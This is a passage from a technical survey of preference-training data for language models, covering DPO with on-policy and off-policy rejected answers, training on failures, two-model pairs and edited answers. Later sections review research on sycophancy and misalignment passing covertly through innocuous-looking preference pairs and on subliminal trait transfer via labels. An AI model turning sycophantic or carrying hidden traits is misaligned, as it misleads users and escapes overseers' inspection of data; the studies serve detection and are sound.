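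A simpler explanation is that the quality of the chosen answers differed. Zephyr's best samples were probably worse than the UltraFeedback answers at first and better after one round of training, while Llama-3's may have been better from the start. This would fit Geng and colleagues' finding that better chosen answers help until they are about as good as the model's own. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because switching to on-policy data replaced both answers in every pair.

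*CroCo* (2026), which trains multilingual models on their own output, has the same problem. When EuroLLM-9B was trained on pairs written by the 3B model Aya, it gained at most 1.7 points, far less than from its own pairs. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the answers, not their quality, but the chosen answers came from a model a third of the size and may well have been worse.

### On-policy rejected answers with fixed chosen ones

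Pan and colleagues analysed DPO with fixed chosen answers and on-policy rejected answers, meaning that the current model writes a new rejected answer for each chosen one at every step. They prove that if β is small, this does almost the same thing as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

The proof starts from the DPO gradient. If β is small, the margin m stays near zero and the weight σ(−m) near ½. The average push on the rejected answers is then proportional to

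Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is π's gradient divided by π. The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

To see why the pushes cancel, suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 60%. It samples that answer 60% of the time, and each time training lowers the answer's logit by an amount proportional to 0.4. The other 40% of the time, training pushes down a different answer, which raises this one's logit by an amount proportional to 0.6. The average change is −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

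Only the gradient from the chosen answers remains, which equals the fine-tuning gradient times β/2. A closer approximation of the weight, ½ − m/4, adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model. To this order, the only effect of the rejected answers is to keep the model near its starting point.

Pan and colleagues tested this with the best UltraFeedback answers as the chosen ones. The table includes two of their runs with fixed rejected answers for comparison. The last column is again the average of their four other benchmarks.

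| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 35.8% | 68.1 |
| DPO, new answers from the model rejected | 37.6% | 68.6 |
| DPO, "high" answers rejected | 33.6% | 69.1 |
| DPO, "worst" answers rejected | 36.5% | 71.2 |

The first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts, although DPO is slightly ahead on all five benchmarks. The last row is more surprising, because bad answers collected in advance improved the other benchmarks by 2.6 points more than the model's own new answers did. The chosen answers were the same, so this is one of the few clean comparisons of sources for the rejected answer.

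### What the small-beta approximation leaves out

The approximation holds only when the margin is small, and a small β doesn't guarantee that, because log-ratios can reach the tens in long answers. At a margin of 0.5, the approximate weight is 0.375 and the true weight is 0.378. At a margin of 4.5, the true weight is 0.011, but the approximate weight is −0.63, which would train the model to prefer the rejected answer.

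Pan and colleagues put part of this discrepancy into an error term. This term should usually weaken the push on the chosen answers, though they argue that it probably does the opposite. The correction to the weight is minus a quarter of the margin, and DPO trains the margin to be positive. So DPO gradually stops training the model to imitate a chosen answer once the model ranks it well above its own answers, while fine-tuning keeps raising that answer's probability.

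The theorem also assumes that nobody judges the rejected answers. The model's output goes in whether it is good or bad, so the average rejected answer contains no information about what to avoid. Most practical methods check the samples first. Suppose a reliable checker lets only failures through, and write F for the total probability that the model fails on the prompt. Each failure then turns up with probability π(y)/F, and the average of the gradients is

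Σ [π(y)/F] ∇log π(y) = ∇F / F = ∇log F

where the sum now runs over the failures only. This is no longer zero. Pushing down new, verified failures lowers the model's total probability of failing on that prompt, and the probability it loses can only go to successes. Failures from another model, or from last week's version of this one, carry no such guarantee. The result holds only on average, for small steps and for one prompt at a time, and it depends on the checker. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used on-policy pairs and still made models less safe, because many of the answers it rejected were refusals.

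### Mixing in a few on-policy pairs

Pan and colleagues also replaced a small share of existing pairs with partly on-policy ones. The AlpacaEval win rate was 34.5% with the best answers chosen and the low ones rejected. Replacing 10% of the pairs raised it to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. Maths scores rose by about a point, and truthfulness fell by about two.

It is unclear whether the improvement came from the chosen answers or the rejected ones. In the published procedure, the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the best. If this new answer scores higher than the existing chosen answer, it becomes the chosen answer and the old one becomes the rejected answer. Otherwise, the new answer becomes the rejected one. So each on-policy rejected answer was the model's best of eight, and some pairs also got better chosen answers. According to the paper's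 appendix, however, the chosen answers stayed the same.

With worse chosen answers, the reported improvement was only 1.9 points. Even that may be too high, because the baseline appears to come from a different dataset. The improvement would be 1.0 point when measured against the run with chosen answers of matching quality, which scored 26.7%.

### A model's own failures against a smaller model's

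*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* makes the cleanest comparison because it changes only which model wrote the rejected answers. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GPT-4o's solutions to coding problems. They then ran DPO on 24,248 other problems, pairing a correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen answer with a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. The failed program came from a smaller model, from the model being trained before its fine-tuning, or from the same model after fine-tuning, which is the most on-policy source. The table shows the average success rate of four sampled programs per test problem.

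| Model trained | Fine-tuning on the chosen answers only | Smaller models' failures | Original version's failures | Fine-tuned version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 to 58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 61.6 to 62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.7 to 65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 66.7 to 67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

The most on-policy failures gave the worst DPO result at every model size. For the three smaller models, leaving out the rejected answers would have been better than using the model's own.

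The paper attributes this result to the model's own failures being too probable. The fine-tuned 14B model gave tokens in its own failed programs a typical probability of 92%, compared with 68% for tokens in a 0.5B model's failed programs. The model's own failed programs often share most of their content with correct ones, so making them less probable also makes much correct content less probable. To test this, the team sampled eight failures per problem from each source and selected either the more or the less probable ones. They kept only problems where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. The less probable failures gave better results for every source, by up to 1.3 points for the smaller models.

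Within the range tested here, rejected answers that were too similar to a correct answer were apparently a bigger problem than improbable ones. This seems to contradict the work on squeezing, in which pushing down improbable answers did the damage, but a typical token probability of 68% is far higher than that of garbled text.

Two other details weaken the case against on-policy data. When the models always picked the most probable token instead of sampling, the 14B model trained on its own failures solved 63.3% of the problems, compared with 62.5% after fine-tuning alone and 63.6% to 64.4% when trained on smaller models' failures. Training the model to reject programs it was likely to write may have spread its probability across more alternatives, which hurts random samples more than the top choice. The team also sampled the failures only once, before DPO began, so the failures became less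 on-policy as training continued.

The advantage of the smaller models' failures also has little to do with particular mistakes. When the team reassigned the rejected programs to other problems, about half to all of the gain over fine-tuning remained. The model can't learn where its own reasoning fails from a program that solves the wrong problem. It may learn only what a weak model's code looks like, not what separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

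### What happens when failures go stale

Reinforcement learning normally penalizes a failed answer less often as that answer becomes less likely, because the model samples it less often. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, raises the log-probability of sampled answers that receive a positive reward and lowers it for those that receive a negative reward.

This no longer works if developers reuse old samples to save computation, because a stored failure keeps coming back however improbable it has become. Since log π(y) has no lower limit, making the failure even less probable always improves the objective. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, showed the effect by training Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own solutions to school maths problems. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first but then ruined it, and by the end most of its solutions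 no longer contained a final answer in the required form.

Their remedy, TOPR, multiplies the push on each failure by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1, where π(y) is the answer's probability under the model being trained and μ(y) is its probability under the model that wrote it. Successes keep their full weight, so the model can still learn good answers to which it gives a low probability. The table tracks a failure that had a 20% probability when the model wrote it. For DPO, it assumes that β is 0.1 and that the chosen answer's probability doesn't change.

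| Current probability | TOPR weight | DPO weight, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

DPO's push against a failure also weakens as the failure becomes rarer, but much more slowly. In the experiment, DPO was more stable than REINFORCE but ended well below TOPR. PPO made little progress because it stops lowering a failure's probability once it has fallen by a fifth.

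Throwing away the failures also kept training stable, but accuracy was substantially lower. Le Roux and colleagues got the best results when successes had only 10% to 20% of the total weight. In another experiment, they sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept one correct solution and filled the rest of the dataset with failures. After several rounds of training, the model solved 79.6% of the problems, compared with 75.4% when they picked solutions at random.

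### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) went further by updating Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on the wrong solutions out of the eight it wrote for each maths problem. The table shows how many test problems the trained models solved in one attempt and how many they solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
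|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures, plus successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct solution did almost as well with a single attempt per problem as a model trained with GRPO. It also kept the variety in its answers that helps a model solve a problem over many attempts, while a model trained only on correct solutions lost some of that variety. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less informative because the test has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

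Training on successes maximises the probability of success, and training on failures minimises the probability of failure. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the two objectives have the same gradient. The difference in results must come from how training estimates that gradient from a few samples, and from details such as reusing a batch for several updates.

Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to each of two correct solutions, A and B, and 20% to a wrong solution, C. The table shows how training on one sample changes the three logits.

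| Update | Chance of this sample | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success A pushed up | 40% | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Success B pushed up | 40% | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Failure C pushed down | 20% | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Average, successes only | | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| Average, failures only | | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The averages are identical, but an update on the failure raises the probability of both correct solutions equally, while an update on a success favours one over the other. The favoured solution is then more likely to come up again, so after many steps the model may keep only one.

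Zhu and colleagues describe a similar mechanism at the level of tokens. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, that probability moves mostly to other tokens that were already likely, through the same softmax effect that causes squeezing. This does less harm when the rejected answers come from the model being trained, because the model seldom samples improbable tokens and so training seldom pushes them down.

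Training on failures depends on the model having good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at maths, and describe the effect as refining what a model already knows. After hundreds of steps, training on failures alone made the model worse, while the version that gave successes a tenth of the usual weight stayed stable. If 63% of the samples are correct, successes then make up about 15% of the total weight, within the range that Le Roux and colleagues found best. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also concludes that training needs both successes, which sharpen correct reasoning, and failures, which encourage exploration.

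Failures are especially useful when a check can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. For example, a program that passes every test may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases that makes failed answers less likely and treats the rest as unlabelled. It scales each update by the share of sampled answers that pass the check, so it makes no update when none pass. The method improved the chance of solving coding, logic and maths problems within a given number of attempts. It would be a poor fit for strict maths checkers that often mark correct answers wrong, because their failures are less reliable labels than their passes.

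## What goes wrong when the two answers come from different models?

One way to build preference pairs without having anyone judge the answers is to take every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weaker one, or from the model being trained. But then anything typical of the strong model's answers also predicts the label, such as a stock opening phrase, frequent headings or length, and the trained model can lower its loss by learning these features.

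Suppose a team wants its model to stop helping people get onto their neighbours' wifi, and always prefers GPT-4o's answer to the model's own. Suppose also, using the feature model from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* again, that the two answers differ in five style features in every pair but differ in safety in only 40% of pairs, because both refuse in the rest. After the first step, each style weight is 2.5 times as large as the safety weight, so safety supplies only 7% of the margin even in a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. Style alone can therefore widen the margin enough to slow training before the model has learned much about safety.

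### How well a mark of the source predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If the chosen model's answers have some feature with probability p and the rejected model's have it with probability q, then guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

½ + ½ |p − q|

If the chosen model uses bullet lists in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, guessing which answer was chosen from the lists alone is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Averaging across subjects can also hide the bias. If the chosen model uses lists in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its letters, and the rejected model does the reverse, the guess is right only 50% of the time across an evenly mixed dataset, but 90% of the time within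 each subject.

Length is the easiest difference between two models' answers to measure. Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They then generated new answers to its prompts using fixed pairs of models.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen answer longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original judged data | 55% | 64 |
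| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

Ordinary DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, which makes length matter even more. If training raises each token's log-ratio by 0.02, a 300-token answer gains 6 and a 100-token answer gains 2. Dividing by length removes this advantage, but longer answers are still chosen more often, so a model can learn to write longer answers anyway.

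Formatting, like length, can distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. On maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length difference, and 100% of the time for another pair of models. Guessing would give 50%. Separate reward models learn similar shortcuts, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases among them.

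### Seven kinds of pairs for safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the answers affects safety. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, building the pairs in seven ways. They gave each resulting model 100 adversarial prompts and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5.

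| Chosen / rejected | Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | Mistral v0.3 | Mistral v0.1 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred / own | 64 | 51 | 56 | 31 | 68 | 69 | 57 |
| GPT-4o / own | 56 | 53 | 52 | 30 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model / own | 50 | 47 | 62 | 33 | 68 | 69 | 55 |
| Best / worst from six peer models | 26 | 39 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 45 | 28 |
| Best / worst from all 11 models | 30 | 25 | 5 | 4 | 39 | 30 | 22 |
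| Human-preferred / human-rejected | 27 | 22 | 25 | 4 | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| Best / worst of own answers | 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 27 | 14 |

A reward model determines which answers count as "best" and "worst." When Llama 3.1 was trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen examples and its own as the rejected ones, it complied harmfully on 56% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 16% when both answers were its own. The pattern was the same on a second safety dataset.

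Average scores on general benchmarks varied little with how the pairs were built. For Llama 3.1, the average over five benchmarks stayed between 56% and 58%. However, Wang and colleagues ran these benchmarks on models trained with general prompts, so the results don't show how safety training affected general ability. Some individual scores also changed more than the averages. When Mistral v0.3 was trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own, it scored 10 points lower on a knowledge test and 11 points higher on TruthfulQA than when it was trained on the original dataset.

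The researchers think the model learns shortcuts, using superficial differences to tell the answers apart instead of learning what makes one safer. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it declined slowly when the model wrote both answers itself. A linear classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected answers separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, while its scores for the chosen and rejected answers overlapped when both came from the model itself. Across all six models and seven datasets, models complied with harmful requests least often when the classifier did moderately well. Where it did poorly, the researchers suspect the two answers hardly differed in safety or the labels were inconsistent.

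They then tried to remove the shortcut from the pairs that set human-preferred answers against the model's own. Harmful compliance started at 51%. It was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after stripping out stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal scores for relevance to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, none of these changes is clearly more than chance. They conclude that subtler features are responsible. That may be right, since each attempt removed one mark and left the others, but we would equally expect these failures if the source of the answers weren't the problem.

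### Is the source really to blame?

Two of the datasets in the table have the same prompts and human-preferred answers and differ only in their rejected answers. One uses answers that people had rejected, and the other uses the model's own. Using the model's own answers raised average harmful compliance from 26% to 57%. So the chosen answers can't be the whole problem, and rejecting the model's own answers gave no protection.

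However, the switch both made the source predict the label and removed the check that the rejected answer was worse. The models had already had safety training, so many of their own answers were probably refusals, which DPO then made less likely. Razin and colleagues made a model less safe in much the same way using only its own answers, so there was no second source for it to recognise.

Adding a reward model fixes both problems at once, because it can choose or reject answers from either source and is less likely to reject a safe one. The better results for the pooled answers therefore fit both explanations. A clearer test would keep GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones but use only pairs where a judge confirmed that the model's own answer was unsafe. If harmful compliance stayed high, wrong labels could not explain it.

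The best evidence that the source itself matters comes from the three datasets that a reward model labelled. Harmful compliance averaged 28% and 22% with pooled answers and 14% with the model's own. The effect is much smaller than in the headline comparison, and for a single model a gap of 8 to 14 points on 100 prompts could be chance, although the model's own answers had the lowest rate for all six models. The ranking also depends on how compliance is measured. On Wang and colleagues' second, cruder measure, based on keywords typical of refusals, the pool of all 11 models was best or tied for best every time. Their tables don't include the models before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the worst datasets made models less safe or failed to make them safer.

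### Pairing two models for general ability

*Olmo 3* deliberately uses the same two models to produce the preference pairs for its thinking models, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. For the 32B thinking model, the DPO stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on a coding benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9, but lowered it on one instruction-following test from 83.9 to 80.6. The safety score rose from 64.8 to 65.3 for the 32B model and from 65.8 to 67.7 for the 7B model.

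The developers made the sources easier to tell apart by filtering out chosen answers that named other AI developers while leaving the rejected answers unfiltered. A model trained on such pairs may learn to avoid one mark of the source, introducing itself as Qwen, and the developers would be glad if it did.

Other open models have used this recipe. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3 as an earlier example, and the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's data, as Olmo Hybrid does. At first, DPO made Instella-MoE less accurate. The same recipe did not harm a model with a standard architecture, so the developers suspected the mechanisms that balance work between Instella-MoE's specialised subnetworks. When they switched these mechanisms off during DPO, training preserved the model's reasoning and improved its answers. Accuracy can therefore drop after training on two-model pairs for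 reasons unrelated to the pairs.

Curci and colleagues got worse results from fixed pairs. The original judged data improved the average scores of all of the first six models they trained. Data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made half of them worse and left the rest unchanged or far behind the versions trained on judged data. For a 1B OLMo 2 model, the judged data added 4.8 points over four benchmarks, while the average fixed pair lowered scores by 0.1. They point out that the models learned to rank the fixed pairs more accurately than the judged ones without improving on the benchmarks. But pairs that differ greatly in quality are also easy to rank, so this doesn't prove that the models were relying on style.

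To test their explanation, they drew answers from nine models instead of two and, still without a judge, used the models' benchmark scores to choose between answers. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one small Qwen model and from 0.82 to 2.00 for a Gemma model. A third model gained less and a fourth not at all, and the results stayed well below those from the judged data. Using more models also changed the quality of the answers, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

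These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose fixed pair matched judged data for an 8B model. Marks of the source can't always ruin training, because Geng and colleagues' pairs must have contained some too. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, GPT-4o wrote only chosen programs, so the source predicted the label perfectly, yet training improved coding. For one 14B model, the team mixed failures from a 1B Llama model with failures from the 14B model's original version. As the Llama share rose from 0% to 100%, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. Rejected programs with their tokens randomly shuffled still worked better than gibberish of the same length. Some of the benefit must therefore come from which tokens appear in a weak model's code, regardless of their order.

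Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in maths in *Decomposing the Delta*. Training a model to prefer a 7B model's reasoning to a 3B model's, without checking any answers, worked as well as training it to prefer correct solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 to incorrect ones by the same model. They also tried every combination of right and wrong solutions, all written by one 4B model. Accuracy on maths rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the training preferred wrong solutions to right ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that a better benchmark score is poor evidence that a model learned the distinction its labels were meant to teach.

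A strong model differs from a weak one mostly in competence, so learning to write like the strong model is close to what developers want when they train for maths or coding. It is a poor way to learn which requests to refuse, because the two models may hardly differ in this, and the weak model may even refuse more often.

### When the source is the lesson

Character training aims to change a model's manner and apparent values. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs much as Wang and colleagues built some of their worst ones. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes every chosen answer, the model being trained writes every rejected one, and no judge compares them. But GLM's prompt includes a "constitution" of about ten statements describing a persona, such as humorous, loving or malevolent, and instructions to embody it. The model being trained gets no such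 instructions, so nearly every pair should differ in the intended trait.

They trained three small models on 11 personas, adding a fine-tuning term and a KL penalty to the DPO loss. To test whether the personas lasted, they had the original model answer a question in its usual voice and then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier's score for recognising the persona (where 1 is perfect) was 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO, and 0.86 to 0.95 after further fine-tuning on the model's reflections about itself and conversations with itself. The models mostly kept their general ability with the loving and "flourishing" personas. With the malevolent persona, Llama 3.1 8B lost 13.5 points on a knowledge test, probably because that persona's constitution includes giving subtly misleading advice.

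The method teaches the persona, but it may also teach GLM's own habits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the persona. But all three models had also learned to prefer GLM's writing to their own, and GLM judged which traits they showed. Training models to prefer answers that GLM wrote without a constitution would show how much of the convergence comes from GLM itself.

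Sometimes developers want a model to learn only the source's style. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct other models' hidden reasoning from their final answers. The chosen examples are reasoning those models wrote, and the rejected ones are synthetic. A judge matched the reconstructions to the right source more often after DPO than after fine-tuning on the chosen examples alone. The gain was about 3 points for three model families and 7 for a fourth that was absent from the preference data.

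### Creating the difference with a prompt

A team can avoid a second source by having one model write both answers under different instructions. Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, tried this for a small chat model. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model's ordinary answers as the rejected ones and compared chosen refusals written by people with ones the model wrote when its system prompt told it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals had neither effect. The report gives no figures, but the comparison is cleaner than most because only the chosen answers changed. The failure was also the opposite of the one in *More is Less*, where the model refused too little.

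*G-Zero* (2026) pairs two answers from the same model, one written with a hint and one without. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) drops the rejected answers and trains a model to match what the same weights produce with a constitution in the prompt.

Using one model doesn't remove every shortcut, because the extra instructions may also change an answer's length or layout. *G-Zero* divides the log-ratios by length for this reason. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) trains a model to speak like a fictional character, and gets its rejected answers by removing the character's typical vocabulary from the prompt. It discards a pair if the ratio of the two lengths falls outside 0.6 to 1.5. The model also writes out its reasoning before each line of dialogue, so the method puts the same reasoning before both answers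 so that DPO can't learn to tell them apart by the reasoning alone.

### Traits that don't show in the pairs

If the chosen answers come from one fixed model and the rejected answers from another, the ratio formula implies that training favours whatever the first model does more often than the second. This could include behaviour that never appears in the data, provided it is linked to behaviour that does.

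*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answer correctly. A user then objects, and the sycophancy rate is the share of answers that the model changes to a wrong one. Olmo 3 7B's rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Qwen3 32B's rate is 22.5 times that of Qwen3 0.6B. Training on only the pairs in which the 32B model's answer is preferred to the 0.6B model's gave a rate of 35%, while training with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

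The team then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The effect also appeared with another starting model, Tülu 3. Its official DPO stage, which used a judged pool of answers, slightly lowered sycophancy, but when the team replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Six other preference losses had at least as much effect as DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone had less than half as much effect as DPO, so the rejected answers contribute a good deal.

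Hardly anything in the data looks sycophantic. Only 11 examples, 0.004% of the total, show a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gives in. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most closely linked to sycophancy didn't reduce it.

It is less certain that sycophancy itself passes from one model to another. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio of two models' sycophancy rates also tends to rise with the gap in their sizes. A tiny model may stick to its answer because it makes little use of what the user has said. Training against its answers might make a model more responsive to users in general, including when they are wrong. Either way, developers would get a behaviour they hadn't asked for and couldn't find by reading the data.

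A trait can also pass through the labels when both answers come from the model being trained. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B continue lists of numbers, five times per prompt. A second copy of the model, with a system prompt saying that it loved cats, acted as judge. The chosen list was the one whose probability rose most under the cat prompt compared with a neutral one, and the rejected list was the one whose probability rose least. Although the numbers had nothing to do with cats, after DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs the model's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.5 points higher than in a control. Training on the reversed pairs lowered it by 7.9 points. The effect was larger for lions and weakest for pandas. This is a small effect in an artificial setting, where the judge and the trained model share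 the same weights.

Ordinary preference data can carry such signals as well. Logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for existing pairs in which a given system prompt would raise the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it, with a 1B OLMo 2 model as the scorer, to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public dataset. Training on the selected pairs made several other models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the system prompt, than training on random pairs did. On Olmo 3's two-model pairs, the same selection raised sycophancy by less than 3 points over a random subset. The sycophancy researchers think this is because the signal is already spread throughout those pairs.

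*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also proposes SALVE, a method for detecting these traits before training. It searches for a system prompt that minimizes the DPO loss on the dataset without changing the model's weights. If the best prompt describes a flatterer, the pairs probably teach flattery. SALVE recovered the traits hidden in the selected data, but the team knew that a single short prompt had shaped that selection. One short prompt may not be enough to describe the differences between two models.

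## What do deliberately corrupted or edited answers teach?

Answers from two different models differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to what the developers want to teach. Creating the second answer by editing the first should avoid this, because the developers change only the part that matters.

### Ways to make a bad answer

Suppose the chosen answer to the prompt about the neighbour's wifi is "You could ask your neighbour for the password, or use your phone as a hotspot." A developer could make a worse answer in several ways.

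- Swap two tokens at random: "You could ask phone neighbour for the password, or use your your as a hotspot."
- Change one fact or step: "You could guess your neighbour's password, or use your phone as a hotspot."
- Tell a capable model to write a flawed answer, such as a fluent reply that recommends a password-cracking tool.
- Take a good answer to a slightly different question: "Hold the reset button for ten seconds, then set a new password." This is fine advice for the owner of the router.
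- Work in the other direction. The model being trained writes "Try a few common passwords, or ask your neighbour", an editor deletes the first suggestion, and the original becomes the rejected answer.

### The case for small edits

If two answers are identical except that one says "ask" where the other says "guess", length, tone and layout can't explain why one is better. Researchers in text classification used this idea before DPO existed. They changed a few words of a training example to flip its label, such as "gripping" to "dull" in a film review, so that the classifier couldn't rely on the rest of the review. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) was already moving away from minimal edits to get more varied examples.

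For DPO, the argument holds exactly up to the edit and then gets weaker. "You could" follows the same text in both answers, so its contributions to the two log-probabilities cancel. At the next word, training raises the probability of "ask" and lowers that of "guess", as intended. But "or use your phone as a hotspot" follows different text in the two answers, so training raises its probability after "ask" and lowers it after "guess", although nothing is wrong with it in either place. The longer the text after the edit, the more good writing DPO trains the model against.

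### Two swapped tokens

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the most extreme test of small edits, in which the rejected answer was a copy of the chosen answer with two tokens switched. The table adds the results on their second benchmark. All rows use the same Llama-3.1-8B model and the same chosen answers.

| Rejected answer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among ordinary answers | 33.7% | 60.3% |
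| Ordinary answers, sampled by implicit reward | 35.8% | 63.8% |
| Random choice, swapped copy in the pool | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Sampled by implicit reward, swapped copy in the pool | 29.0% | 58.1% |
| Always the swapped copy | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The model in the last row probably does worse than it would with no preference training. Pan and colleagues measured 12.7% on AlpacaEval for a model with the same base and fine-tuning data, though with a different judge. Random choice picks the swapped copy about one time in six, so a proportional loss would be a sixth of the drop from 33.7% to 1.1%, or about 5 points, but the model lost 10. On Arena-Hard, the loss was about proportional.

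Chen, Liu and colleagues blame the small edit distance, citing earlier work in which DPO made chosen answers less likely when the two texts were nearly the same (likelihood displacement again). Another possible explanation is that the model can reject every swapped copy by noticing that the sentence is broken, which it could do before training, so the pairs teach it nothing useful. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The artificial error did much worse than real answers from other models, but few developers would build a dataset from errors this crude.

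If displacement is the main problem, a different loss should help. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The report recommends this loss particularly for pairs with small edit distances. Chosen and rejected answers can also be closely similar without nearly identical wording. *ChainPrune* (2026), which trains models to prefer shorter reasoning, shows a pair whose two solutions use the same algebra, and describes the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers rising and falling together.

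### Improving the answer instead of spoiling it

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, edited answers to improve them. In their method, CLAIR, the rejected answer is always one that the model being trained wrote itself, and a stronger model revises it into the chosen answer with as few changes as possible.

In one example, a user gives a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers that Paris accounts for "only 2 out of 5" restaurants. GPT-4-turbo corrects the number to three, but also adds a line about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" that doesn't fix any error.

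That amount of change is typical of the revisions. On average, turning an answer into its revision takes 1,108 single-character changes, compared with 1,258 for two separate samples from the same model. An answer and its revision share 43% of their tokens, compared with 39% for the separate samples. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this the best contrast "by a wide margin", but the margin is wide only compared with answers from different models.

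They built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. The table shows the largest change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

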